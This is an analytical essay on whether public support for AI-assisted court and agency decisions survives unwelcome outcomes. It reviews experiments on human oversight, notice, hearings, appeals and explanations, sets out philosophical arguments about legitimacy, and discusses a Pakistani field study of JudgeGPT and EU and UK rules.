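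Later work suggests that a little human involvement is almost as effective. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human, an algorithm or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation made each decision. According to NJB's notice of a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the judge's review was either thorough or brief. People thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone, but this gap disappeared when a human had the final say, even after minimal review.

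Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials checked the flagged applications without knowing why the risk model had flagged them. Participants in an experiment might well have rated that arrangement as fair if they had read only that an official had reviewed each case.

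With a human reviewer, the gap disappeared among White and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals. One possible reason is that people extend their existing goodwill towards judges to an algorithm that a human reviews, so the reviewer does least for people who expect judges to treat them badly. This would also explain why trust in government went with support for AI in Britain only while officials or politicians stayed in charge. But race and politics are only indirect measures of goodwill towards judges.

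Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed decisions made jointly by a human and an AI much as they viewed human decisions. They rated decisions by AI judges as less fair, both in the procedure and in how the judge treated people.

Other experiments have found little or no benefit from oversight. An online experiment about loan applications with 267 participants found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. In the experiment that offered Mechanical Turk workers a real qualification, telling them that staff reviewed the algorithm's results made almost no difference. These workers had just passed or failed, whereas participants in the court experiments judged invented cases. A human reviewer stands out in an invented case because readers have little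 else to go on, while someone who has just lost pays more attention to the result. Oversight will probably do less for real claimants than the court experiments suggest.

### Telling people that software was involved

Notice lets people object to the software and spares them from learning about it later, perhaps from a news story about its mistakes. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, the program was rated about 22 points higher on average with notice alone than with neither notice nor oversight. Adding oversight to notice raised the rating by just over half as much.

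The wording of the cases probably inflated this difference. When the agency gave no notice, the case stated that it "does not notify citizens or provide oversight". Respondents may have been punishing the agency for secrecy they would not have known about in real life.

If a real agency doesn't tell people that it used a program, they will usually assume an official decided. If they rate the decision as they would an official's, it would get about −9 on Waldman and Martin's scale, compared with about −4 with notice. If they later discovered that the agency had hidden its program, the rating might fall to about −26. On these figures, secrecy doesn't improve the agency's rating even while it lasts, and discovery lowers it by about 18 points. The 5-point difference between notice and an undiscovered program is weak evidence because different people rated the officials and the program, but the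 drop after discovery is much larger.

Telling people that a program would make an important decision was not enough to satisfy them. The type of decision still affected how legitimate they considered the program when they were only given notice, but it made no detectable difference when a human oversaw the program. Knowing that a program will decide her parole is of little use to someone who can't do anything about it.

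People also care where the data come from. Ratings were lower when the decision relied on people's online browsing than when it relied on data the agency had gathered for that purpose, by about 8 points for programs and 23 for officials. Waldman and Martin suggest that people may doubt whether officials can make sense of so much varied information. An agency that tells claimants it uses software may therefore gain more by also saying which records the software uses, if it collected them for that decision.

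Every respondent in this study knew from the start whether a program or officials made the decision. The study therefore did not measure how people react when they learn about the program after accepting a refusal, which is when hidden software could do the most damage to goodwill. To test that, researchers could let people react to a decision first, tell half of them a week later that a program was used, and then ask everyone whether the agency should keep its right to decide.

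### Giving people a hearing

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because the person affected takes part by presenting evidence and arguments for a decision in her favour. If a machine can't respond to arguments, a hearing before one would be an empty ritual. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether the public agrees.

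In two experiments, Americans read about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a criminal sentence. The cases varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person affected had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that a person could understand the reasons for it. Participants rated proceedings before human judges as fairer, but a hearing increased perceived fairness for both human and AI judges.

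An AI judge with extra safeguards could therefore seem as fair as a human judge without them, which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call "algorithmic offsetting". For example, people might rate an AI judge that hears the parties about as highly as a human judge who decides without a hearing. This does not help a court that already holds hearings, because people would still see its human judges as fairer. It matters more for agencies that refuse thousands of claims a week without speaking to anyone, because their realistic alternative to an automated hearing may be no hearing.

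In the American study, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the preference for human judges than beliefs about whether the judge understood the person or gave them a voice. The Dublin study was about a different question, why explanations increase trust in an AI-assisted ruling, and there respect mattered most. An agency could therefore improve trust by treating people with respect and still find that they would rather have an official decide, because they expect an official to make fewer mistakes.

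If people mainly want accuracy, a hearing could help by making decisions more accurate. A reviewer who sees only the file might approve the software's match between the claimant and a stranger with a similar name and a good salary, but the claimant could quickly point out the error. She would then keep her payment, so the hearing would do more than make a refusal easier to accept. A hearing could not help in the same way if the software had read her income correctly but the law set the limit too low for her to qualify.

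Perceived fairness also differs from acceptance here. In one of the Swedish experiments, letting pupils discuss the class money before experts decided hardly raised their acceptance. Defendants facing prison probably care more than pupils about having a chance to speak, but Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's participants rated proceedings that other people went through. Their experiments therefore did not measure how much a hearing comforts a defendant who is then sent to prison.

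### Letting people appeal

An appeal gives people who lose a decision a second chance to win and a way to object without rejecting the institution. This makes it the safeguard closest to Easton's idea of diffuse support, although researchers have rarely studied it in those terms.

People generally want a human to handle their appeal. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that this is because they want control over the process, to improve their chance of a favourable result, and see a human reviewer as easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people who wanted more control over their lives preferred human reviewers more strongly.

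This finding fits Engel's tax experiment, in which participants wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred. It also suggests a limit to appeals. If a claimant values human review because she hopes to persuade the reviewer, she may react badly when the reviewer listens and refuses her again. If 100 people appeal and 30 succeed, the other 70 have lost twice, the second time to a human. Asking people which reviewer they would prefer doesn't show how those 70 feel afterwards.

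The loan experiment also tested the effect of letting people contest the decision. The chance to do so made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Both perceptions made the decision seem fairer overall, and the researchers found no sign that either changed the effect of the other. A lender or agency that can offer only one could not assume from this that an explanation will substitute for an appeal. A refused loan also differs from a refused benefit because the applicant can try another bank.

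Appeals also protect people only if reviewers are prepared to disagree with the computer. The law professor Danielle Citron proposed in 2007 that agencies record how their systems reach decisions and teach hearing officers that machines make mistakes. Waldman and Martin mention her proposals but tested simpler safeguards, partly because respondents without legal training might not understand legal remedies. Their results therefore don't show whether a well-designed appeal would make people more willing to accept a decision. Experiments on single cases also don't capture what happened in Robodebt, where tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging but the agency kept using it for everyone else.

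### Do safeguards protect lasting goodwill?

Researchers measured nearly all of these effects within minutes and asked about a particular decision or way of deciding. A safeguard might make each refusal a little less damaging to an agency's goodwill. In the earlier model of repeated losses, a group that lost 4 points of support a year eventually fell from 60 to 40. Suppose that explanations reduced the annual loss by a fifth, to 3.2 points, in line with the rough estimate for acceptance above. With the same recovery rate of 0.2, the group would settle at:

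$$60 - \frac{3.2}{0.2} = 44$$

That is a modest gain, and it assumes that an explanation protects goodwill as much as it protects acceptance of a single decision. The real effect could be larger if people come to expect fair treatment after years of receiving proper reasons, as Esaiasson and colleagues thought possible. It could also be negative if an agency promises human review and officials are found to be approving recommendations without reading them. That agency may lose more goodwill than one that never made the promise, because the public would learn about the errors and the false promise at the same time.

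Safeguards may also work differently depending on how much goodwill an institution already has. Waldman and Martin did not test whether the legitimacy of an algorithm's decisions depends on the legitimacy of the authority that uses it. They cite Zeng's 2020 study of China, where the perceived legitimacy of government algorithms depended largely on how people saw the government and the Communist Party. If that holds elsewhere, people may not believe explanations from an agency they distrust, and may have less need of them from one they trust. Henning and Langenbach asked participants about their attitudes to the administration only after showing them the decisions, so the answers could reflect what participants had read. Asking beforehand would have let the researchers check whether the effect of explanations depended on prior goodwill.

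Courts and agencies could also collect this evidence from people with real cases. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice* (2026) reviewed research on AI in administrative, civil and family justice in the UK. According to Scott Jones's *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (2026), the review found that justice bodies measure AI's efficiency but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. A tribunal that introduces AI could give a random half of its losing parties a fuller explanation, then ask all of them six months later whether the tribunal should keep its right to decide such cases.

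## Should public support for AI-assisted decisions survive unpopular outcomes?

Whether public support should survive a refusal is a question about normative legitimacy, meaning an authority's actual right to decide, and surveys cannot answer it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that researchers studying automated decisions often confuse this right with public acceptance. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is claiming that the police have no right to use it, and a poll showing that most people accept it would not refute her.

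### The case for support that lasts

A state that applies general rules will always disappoint somebody. Suppose a tribunal awards housing support to a refugee family whose neighbours want them gone. If the tribunal kept its authority only while most people liked its decisions, the family could lose their legal right to support once it became unpopular. Similarly, a tax office that needed every taxpayer's agreement would collect only from people who agreed to pay.

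Automation might strengthen this argument. *The Threat of Algocracy*, by the philosopher John Danaher, discusses Tal Zarsky's claim that automation can protect minorities because it leaves less room for officials' unconscious biases. Zarsky suspects that some unease about automation comes from privileged people who could previously count on officials to scrutinize others instead. If he is right, a program might be unpopular because it treats people evenly, and withdrawing support would reward prejudice. Danaher does not endorse the claim, since programmers can build their own biases into a system. The Dutch tax administration's risk model, which used nationality as a factor, shows that this worry is justified.

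Democracy provides another reason to accept unwelcome decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic that democratic authorisation can ground the right to use automated systems. Under such authorisation, citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. On that view, someone who rejects every decision that goes against her is claiming more influence than her fellow citizens have. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that rich and well-connected people have more influence in real democracies, and conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees.

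However, the argument covers only the power that citizens have authorised, and automation can create new power. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, gave a private company some influence over who stays in jail before trial. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that nobody had authorised the company to have that influence. Accurate estimates wouldn't be enough to justify it, just as being far better than a friend at managing money wouldn't give someone the right to take over the friend's bank account. The goodwill a court has earned therefore doesn't automatically justify accepting its software supplier's influence.

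Lasting support also reduces the temptation to decide cases according to public opinion. Metzger (2020), in *Considering Legitimacy*, argues that a court's strategic concern for its public legitimacy can be appropriate. That is easier to defend for a supreme court, which can often choose between a broad and a narrow ruling, than for a benefits office. If the law entitles a claimant to a payment, the office's reputation is no reason to refuse it.

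### How goodwill can protect a faulty system

Public confidence can be badly misplaced. Stone and Mittelstadt give the examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. They think people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because people grow reluctant to question anything that becomes part of daily life, they tend to see computers as objective, and suppliers often keep secret how the systems work. A system could therefore gain acceptance just by staying in use.

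Brinkmann (2023) argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and that people of average ability sometimes cannot detect such injustice even when they look. They may then be unable to know whether their institutions are legitimate. In Brinkmann's example, a working-class student of colour leaves an elite college after constant, subtle discrimination, and his tutors, his classmates and perhaps the student himself conclude that he lacked talent. The argument is about what is possible and doesn't estimate how often this happens. A few wrong refusals would not amount to extreme injustice, but a program that wrongly refused one ethnic group for years might.

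Gibson and Nelson (2014) raise a version of this worry in the title of their paper, *Can the U.S. supreme court have too much legitimacy?* But a claimant can accept an agency's right to decide and still appeal its decision. Accepting that right is different from presuming that a system's decisions are probably correct, and it is the presumption that protects a faulty system.

That reply is sound in principle but weaker in practice, because the two attitudes tend to go together. Positivity theory holds that goodwill toward courts leads people to presume that they decide fairly. If the same is true of a benefits agency, its strongest supporters will be the least likely to check its work.

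### What a fall in appeals can conceal

In the Dublin experiment with UK adults, explaining an AI-assisted ruling made people less inclined to appeal. Whether an agency should welcome this depends on which people decide not to appeal.

In an invented example, an agency refuses 10,000 claims a month, 9,000 correctly and 1,000 by mistake. When the agency uses its old refusal letter, 20% of the correctly refused people and 60% of the wrongly refused appeal. Reviewers overturn 80% of the mistakes that reach them and never overturn a correct refusal.

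The agency then tries two new letters. A reassuring letter describes how carefully the system works, and appeals fall by a third in both groups. A specific letter lists the earnings and dates behind the refusal, which helps more wrongly refused people notice the mistake and more correctly refused people see that they have no case.

| Each month | Old letter | Reassuring letter | Specific letter |
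|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by correctly refused people | 1,800 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 600 | 400 | 700 |
| All appeals | 2,400 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Mistakes corrected | 480 | 320 | 560 |
| Mistakes left standing | 520 | 680 | 440 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 20% | 20% | 35% |

Both letters cut appeals by 800 a month, but the reassuring letter leaves 160 more mistakes uncorrected than before, while the specific one leaves 80 fewer. An agency that counted only appeals would think the letters equally good. The success rate of appeals would not reveal the harm from the reassuring letter either, because it stays at 20%. To discover the harm, the agency would have to recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. The share of mistakes among these rises from about 5% to 7% with the reassuring letter and falls to under 4% with the specific one.

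The harm grows if a single software fault causes all the mistakes. Suppose officials look for a common cause only after 960 appeals have succeeded. They would start looking after two months with the old letter and after three with the reassuring one. The program would wrongly refuse another 1,000 people in the extra month, leaving 2,040 uncorrected mistakes instead of 1,040. Even this assumes that successful appeals eventually prompt officials to act, which did not happen for years in Robodebt.

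Fewer appeals also save money, which some theories of justice count as a benefit. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe the legal scholar Richard Posner's view that legal procedures should minimise the combined cost of errors and administration. The reassuring letter prevents 800 appeals but leaves 160 more mistakes uncorrected. By Posner's test, the letter would be worth sending if an uncorrected mistake cost society less than five appeals.

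The philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this kind of bargain because he thought a person with the law on her side is entitled to win even if society as a whole loses by it. But he did not think anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible. He thought a democracy could decide how much to spend on avoiding mistakes, provided everyone runs an equal risk of injustice. A legislature could therefore defend a modest budget for appeals, but the reassuring letter would be harder to defend if poorer or less confident claimants were more likely to give up.

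### Explanations that help people object

An explanation can make a refusal easier to bear or easier to challenge. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has held that the right's main purpose is to let them contest the result. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that this right covers only decisions made solely by machine, so it would not help a litigant whose judge had used AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a right to an explanation that also covers systems assisting judges.

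Neither law settles how much the explanation must contain. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict how a case will end but can explain only how the system works in general. A litigant could use this to argue that the court should not rely on the tool, but not to show where it went wrong in her case. Metikoš and van Domselaar therefore favour explanations of the result in each case.

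They also want explanations to be faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the result. Some methods only approximate a complex model by changing the input slightly, observing how the output changes and inferring which features mattered. Several conflicting explanations may fit the same model. Suppose a program flags a claimant because her bank account number once belonged to someone else, but the approximate explanation gives her irregular hours as the reason. She brings timesheets to the hearing to account for her hours, and loses because she never addressed the bank account number.

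Some philosophers think this standard is too strict. John Zerilli and his colleagues see a double standard in demanding more of machines than of judges. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and litigants argue with the reasons a judge gives, whatever the real cause of the ruling. On this view, a plausible explanation still treats the litigant as a rational person and lets her take part. Metikoš and van Domselaar answer that taking part is not enough if it leaves the errors in place. They warn that explanations such as the reassuring letter could become "procedural sedatives", which make a process feel fairer while injustice continues.

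Faithful explanations may require simpler models, which are sometimes less accurate. Metikoš and van Domselaar think the loss of accuracy may be worth accepting, partly because a litigant who can really challenge the system may correct mistakes that a more accurate model would still make. That is plausible for a wrong address or salary but much less so for a subtle statistical bias, as they recognise when they discuss the objection that litigants and their lawyers usually cannot audit software.

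People also differ in the knowledge, money and time they can devote to an appeal. Metikoš and van Domselaar build on relational theories of procedural justice, which hold that a fair procedure treats people as social equals. They conclude that courts must help weaker litigants to object effectively. They add that journalists, campaign groups, lawyers and judges have to look for errors too, because individual litigants can't always correct such injustices.

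### Who is owed an explanation?

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that officials owe explanations to the whole political community. Citizens authorise officials to govern, so a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are using that power properly. Lazar illustrates this with a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, she cannot know whether he has any authority, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

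A claimant who was never entitled to the money may have no grievance of her own when an agency refuses her. But if the agency used evidence it had no right to use, Lazar thinks other citizens still have a grievance, because the power it exercises belongs to them.

Lazar argues that agencies should be able to show which rules and data a system uses, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its decisions, and which people are responsible for it. They need not explain every technical detail or write to everyone about every case. Lazar cites Robodebt as a case in which an explanation revealed that the system was applying a rule it should not have applied.

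One objection is that people would rather have an accurate system than one that can be explained, just as patients prefer a drug that works to one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has safeguards that government often lacks. Researchers can test a drug in trials, and doctors usually want what their patients want. An agency trying to cut spending may not share its claimants' goals, and some of its predictions can't be checked.

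Danaher asks for more than Lazar does. He uses "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit what people can do, even if a human remains involved. His example is Amazon's warehouses, where software puts goods wherever there is space and workers can't find them without its help. A caseworker could come to depend on a risk score in the same way. Danaher argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder and so threatens legitimacy. By his standard, taxpayers must be able to examine the factors a program uses to find likely evaders, not just be told that it finds them.

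He doubts that human review solves the problem. A reviewer can't check a score that is too complicated for her to understand, and if only specialists can interpret it, the public will depend on them. Yet he does not recommend abandoning algorithms, because they may catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. He also accepts that better results count towards legitimacy.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a reply to Danaher, accepts that opaque government can be illegitimate, but only because opacity leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties towards the public. This is narrower than Danaher's claim, but AI-assisted decisions can still be illegitimate under it. The official who signs a refusal has a duty to give reasons, and she breaches it if she can't find out why the program recommended refusing.

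Stone and Mittelstadt offer a way to limit the dependence on specialists. Parliaments authorise insurers to set premiums and forbid them to discriminate, without calculating anyone's premium. Parliaments could likewise set limits for an agency's software and leave the technical choices to experts. This answers part of Danaher's worry, though someone still has to check whether the experts stayed within the limits.

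### Can the public tell a mistake from an unwelcome result?

Mistakes can justify withdrawing support for AI-assisted decisions, but mere dislike of the outcomes does not. Every institution makes mistakes, so a single one is a reason to correct the decision, not to reject the agency's right to decide. Repeated mistakes that officials ignore or hide are a much better reason to reject it. On Lazar's argument, people may also object to a system that makes no mistakes if nobody authorised it. Someone who merely dislikes a policy can vote against it and still accept the decisions made under it.

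People are often poor judges of which situation they are in. Participants in the Swedish experiments thought the same procedure was less fair when they lost. But respondents in Waldman and Martin's experiment lowered their ratings as the stated error rate rose, so people can respond to mistakes when they are told how common mistakes are. Those respondents had lost nothing themselves, which probably made this easier.

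A claimant can usually recognise an error in her own file, such as a salary she never earned, but she can't see a pattern of errors across claimants. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 4 in every 100 claimants born in the country and 8 in every 100 born abroad. None of the eight can tell whether she would still have been refused if she had been born in the country, and only someone with figures for both groups can see that claimants born abroad are wrongly refused twice as often. Brinkmann makes the same point about injustices that take statistical work to detect.

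For some predictions, even experts can't identify the individual mistakes. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Similarly, when England cancelled exams, nobody could observe what grades pupils would have earned. The public can still judge whether the method was defensible, but can't find out whether it was wrong about a particular person.

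Dislike of an outcome has some value, because people who lose have a motive to look for faults. After the Supreme Court's health care ruling, reports of how the chief justice had reached his decision seemed to trouble only people who felt they had lost. Stone and Mittelstadt also value public disapproval as a source of pressure, and cite the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter has objected to theories on which a decision could be legitimate even if nobody could tell that it was. She thinks the main purpose of the idea of legitimacy is to settle how people should act, and a standard that nobody can apply can't do that. Brinkmann replies that people also use the idea to criticise existing institutions, and that this criticism would have little force if it covered only wrongs that everyone could already see. Both uses matter to a claimant with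 a refusal letter. She has to decide whether to comply based on what she can find out now. If an audit later shows that the program wrongly refused people like her twice as often as others, she will have a new reason to withdraw her support.

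## What does the court evidence imply for introducing AI into state decisions?

A government that brings AI into benefit, tax or visa decisions can apply lessons from court research only where its decisions resemble a court's. Most of those lessons come from studies of the US Supreme Court, which issues a few dozen full rulings a year in disputes that hardly any people are party to.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

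Agencies decide far more cases than the Supreme Court, and each decision affects someone with something at stake. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a memo for American state governments, says that AI decisions on food aid, Medicaid health cover and disability payments can affect tens of millions of people on low incomes. Lower courts are more like agencies than like the Supreme Court. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that the courts in an average Pakistani district resolve about 29,200 cases a year, and that the average trial judge in its study decides 115 a month.

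A Supreme Court ruling reaches the public through the news on the same day, so a survey that month can detect a shock such as Dobbs. An agency refuses people one at a time, and if each refusal slightly reduces goodwill toward the agency, the total loss could be large before any journalist or pollster noticed.

An agency may also gain less support than a court does from the decisions people like. Court researchers found that people credit a court for rulings they welcome and largely forgive the rest. But a claimant who receives the money the law promises her may think the agency has only done its job. In the earlier invented example, a court gained two points of support from each ruling a person liked and lost one from each they disliked. If an agency lost one point for each refusal but gained a quarter of a point for each payment, it would have to grant 80% of claims to keep its support from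 falling. Nobody has measured these values for an agency.

Software also changes in ways that a bench of judges does not. Mehmood and colleagues studied JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a searchable library of 129,235 Pakistani rulings and statutes. Its operators could replace the underlying model without changing the screen judges see, and litigants would not notice. A good record under the old model would then be weak evidence about the new one. Lasting goodwill therefore has to attach to the institution, which has to recheck its software after every change.

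### Which lessons carry over

In the table, "AI studies" means that surveys or experiments about AI directly support the advice. "Analogy" means that only research on courts supports it, and "untested" means that neither does.

| Advice | Grade | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with uses the public already accepts | AI studies | Approval of each use |
| Rely on early successes to win acceptance of contested uses | Untested | A study of workplace algorithms points against it |
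| Keep losses from falling repeatedly on one group | Analogy | Support for the US Supreme Court by party |
| Keep a human institution visibly responsible | AI studies | Ratings of single decisions |
| Recreate robes and courtrooms online | Untested | Court symbols helped with some people and hurt with others |
| Announce changes of model or supplier | Untested | None |

Even the best-graded advice has narrow support, because the AI studies behind it did not examine whether an agency should keep its right to decide.

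Surveys in Germany, Britain and Japan found more support for AI in simple or routine tasks than in complex or political ones, so an agency that starts with translation will probably meet less opposition than one that starts with refusals. But a popular use can still be dangerous. Fighting fraud was one of the more widely accepted reasons for using algorithms in Sidhu and colleagues' survey, probably because most respondents pictured someone else being investigated. The Dutch risk model was meant to detect fraud, so an agency that chose its first use by opinion poll might choose one of the most harmful.

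Nobody has tested whether a good record in low-stakes work makes people more willing to accept a refusal later. Older high courts may have built loyalty by pleasing one group after another, which gives some reason to think it could. But workers whose tasks an algorithm had assigned were no more willing than others to see governments use AI. An early failure might do lasting damage, since people generalise from one algorithm's mistakes to others. The Federation of American Scientists advises state leaders to ask whether to use AI at all before they ask how, and an agency can follow that advice without waiting for better evidence.

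Davis and Hitt's work on Democrats and the Supreme Court suggests that losses damage legitimacy most when they keep falling on the same group. An agency can't spread refusals evenly across groups, because the law determines who qualifies, but it can control how often its software singles out the same people. Suppose a program checks 10% of claimants each year. If it selects them at random, about 41% of claimants face at least one check in five years, and fewer than 1% face three or more. If it ranks everyone by a score that never changes, the same 10% are checked every year and learn to expect suspicion, while the other 90% are never checked. Scoring may catch more fraud, so the agency would have to weigh that against the harm to this group. It could perhaps add some random checks or leave people alone for a while after they pass one.

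The case for keeping an institution responsible is stronger. In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people did not hold one state's failed algorithm against another state's when an official had the final say. In Ozer and colleagues' study, judges who followed an algorithm were still blamed. But because even very light review can reassure people, an agency can't judge from the public's reaction whether its reviewers are doing enough.

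We don't know whether a letterhead, an official's name or a video hearing affects how people see an online decision in the way that robes and gavels affect how they see a court's. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, letters with an official's signature scored higher than letters that announced a fully automated decision, but the letters also differed in who had made the decision, so the signature may not explain the result. The gavel and robes made the Supreme Court's weakest supporters more resistant, so a crest on a refusal letter might do the same to the claimants who trust an agency least. An agency could test this cheaply by sending the same letter with and without the crest.

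### What happened when judges in Pakistan used AI

Almost all the evidence on AI comes from invented cases or surveys, so a field experiment in working courts is valuable. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, roughly half of Pakistan's total, to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it. The second, of 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

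Training affected use more than access did. Judges who had the specific lectures logged in about 56 more times than judges without the tool, compared with about 10 more times for those who had only the general course. In nearly 60% of requests, judges sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked the software to do something closer to deciding, such as assessing the right outcome or writing the reasoning with little input from them. These judges said they spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, which is roughly 37 minutes per decision at 115 decisions a month, so it is easy to see why they might be tempted to delegate.

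To measure the effect on courts, the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the tool and the specific training in March 2024. In a district where 20% of judges had received both, the courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than they would have otherwise, a rise of 6.3%.

The study does report appeals, but only those heard by other judges in the same trial courts. An increase of 20 percentage points in the share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a reduction of less than 1% of the average rate. Mehmood and colleagues call this result suggestive because it did not hold under their strictest statistical corrections. They cannot yet say whether higher courts overturn more of the trained judges' decisions, since such appeals take years.

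The total number of appeals can rise even though the appeal rate is lower. If courts resolve 6.3% more cases and the rate falls by less than 1%, appeals rise by more than 5%. People whose cases had waited for years may be glad of a quicker decision, but more of them also receive a disappointing one.

The experiment did not measure whether litigants accepted the decisions. Its data come from surveys of judges, the tool's usage records, court statistics and written opinions. A steady appeal rate could mean that losing parties accepted AI-assisted rulings as readily as other rulings, but it could equally mean that they did not know about the AI or could not afford to appeal. The study is good evidence that AI can help courts work faster without an obvious fall in quality, but it did not measure either kind of public support.

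### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI that helps to decide benefit claims, asylum applications or court cases as high-risk. Agencies that use such systems will have to put trained people with real authority in charge of overseeing them, and tell the people affected. This summer the EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

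Agencies have longer to bring software they already use into compliance. Under the amended text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system in use before December 2027 comes under the Act only when its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency could therefore launch a scoring program in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before these duties applied.

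The Act also gives people whom a decision seriously affects the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right covers AI-assisted decisions that officials make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, argues that these explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively, as the specific refusal letter did in the earlier example.

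It is unclear whether a claimant can use this right today. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the right's original starting date as 2 August 2026. The amendment kept that date but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Without those rules, an agency could argue that the right does not yet apply to anything.

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, separately restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and lets people ask for human intervention. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise text among governments seemed to drop the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that governments agreed their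 position in October and will now negotiate over the final law, so the existing rule still stands.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead allows fully automated decisions more widely, but people must be able to learn about them, contest them and ask for a human to step in. The Act treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which gives agencies a legal reason to avoid token review. In Brazil, the courts' own rules ban some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and attach safeguards to others (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025, *JudgeGPT*, an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool).

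These laws most clearly reflect the advice to keep people responsible. They only partly reflect the advice to start with low-stakes uses, because the EU and Brazil set stricter rules for riskier systems but don't require agencies to introduce safer ones first. The EU's delay may even encourage agencies to start with contested decisions, since they can introduce AI there before the main duties begin.

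According to the European Parliament and Council's law, biased tools for permits and licences can shut certain groups out of public services. The law now lets agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an agency can't easily discover that its refusals fall disproportionately on one ethnic group. However, the new provision doesn't require agencies that merely use a system to look for bias.

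### A survey programme that could settle the question

Governments mostly measure output, trust and satisfaction. Australia surveys people about their trust in and satisfaction with each public service, American state courts commission polls on confidence, and Pakistan publishes yearly counts of closed cases and appeals. None of these figures shows whether people think an institution should keep its right to decide.

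Before introducing AI, an agency could measure specific and diffuse support separately. An independent organisation would survey claimants, who might otherwise fear that their answers could affect their payments. For specific support, it could ask how satisfied they are with the agency's handling of claims. For diffuse support, it could ask whether the agency should keep deciding such claims even if it made many decisions that most people disliked. Another question would cover the use of AI.

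Each new claim would then be randomly assigned to an official working alone or with AI. Comparing people with the same outcome would be difficult because the AI may change who gets refused. If it leads officials to refuse more borderline claims, the people refused with its help will differ from those refused by officials alone. The researchers could reduce this problem by concentrating on clear cases, such as incomes far above or far below the limit, where officials should reach the same decision with or without AI. Those cases would test whether people accept correct decisions. Mistakes would need a separate analysis, since no agency could ethically refuse valid claims for an experiment.

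The survey organisation would question the same people a month after the decision and again after a year. The buffering test described earlier would show whether prior goodwill softens a refusal less when AI is involved. If belief in the agency's right to decide fell further among people refused with AI than among those refused without it, the software would be weakening the agency's authority.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that acceptance scores from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, and that people divide equally among the eight combinations of AI or no AI, winning or losing, and high or low goodwill. For an 80% chance of detecting that AI weakens the buffer by *d* points, the number of people required is about:

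$$N = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 8 \times 25}{d}\right)^2$$

Detecting a weakening of 10 points would take about 3,100 people, and detecting one of 5 points would take about 12,500. If two in five dropped out before the last interview, the smaller study would have to start with about 5,200. Most experiments on AI and public decisions have had fewer participants than that, but an agency that decides millions of claims has enough people to ask.

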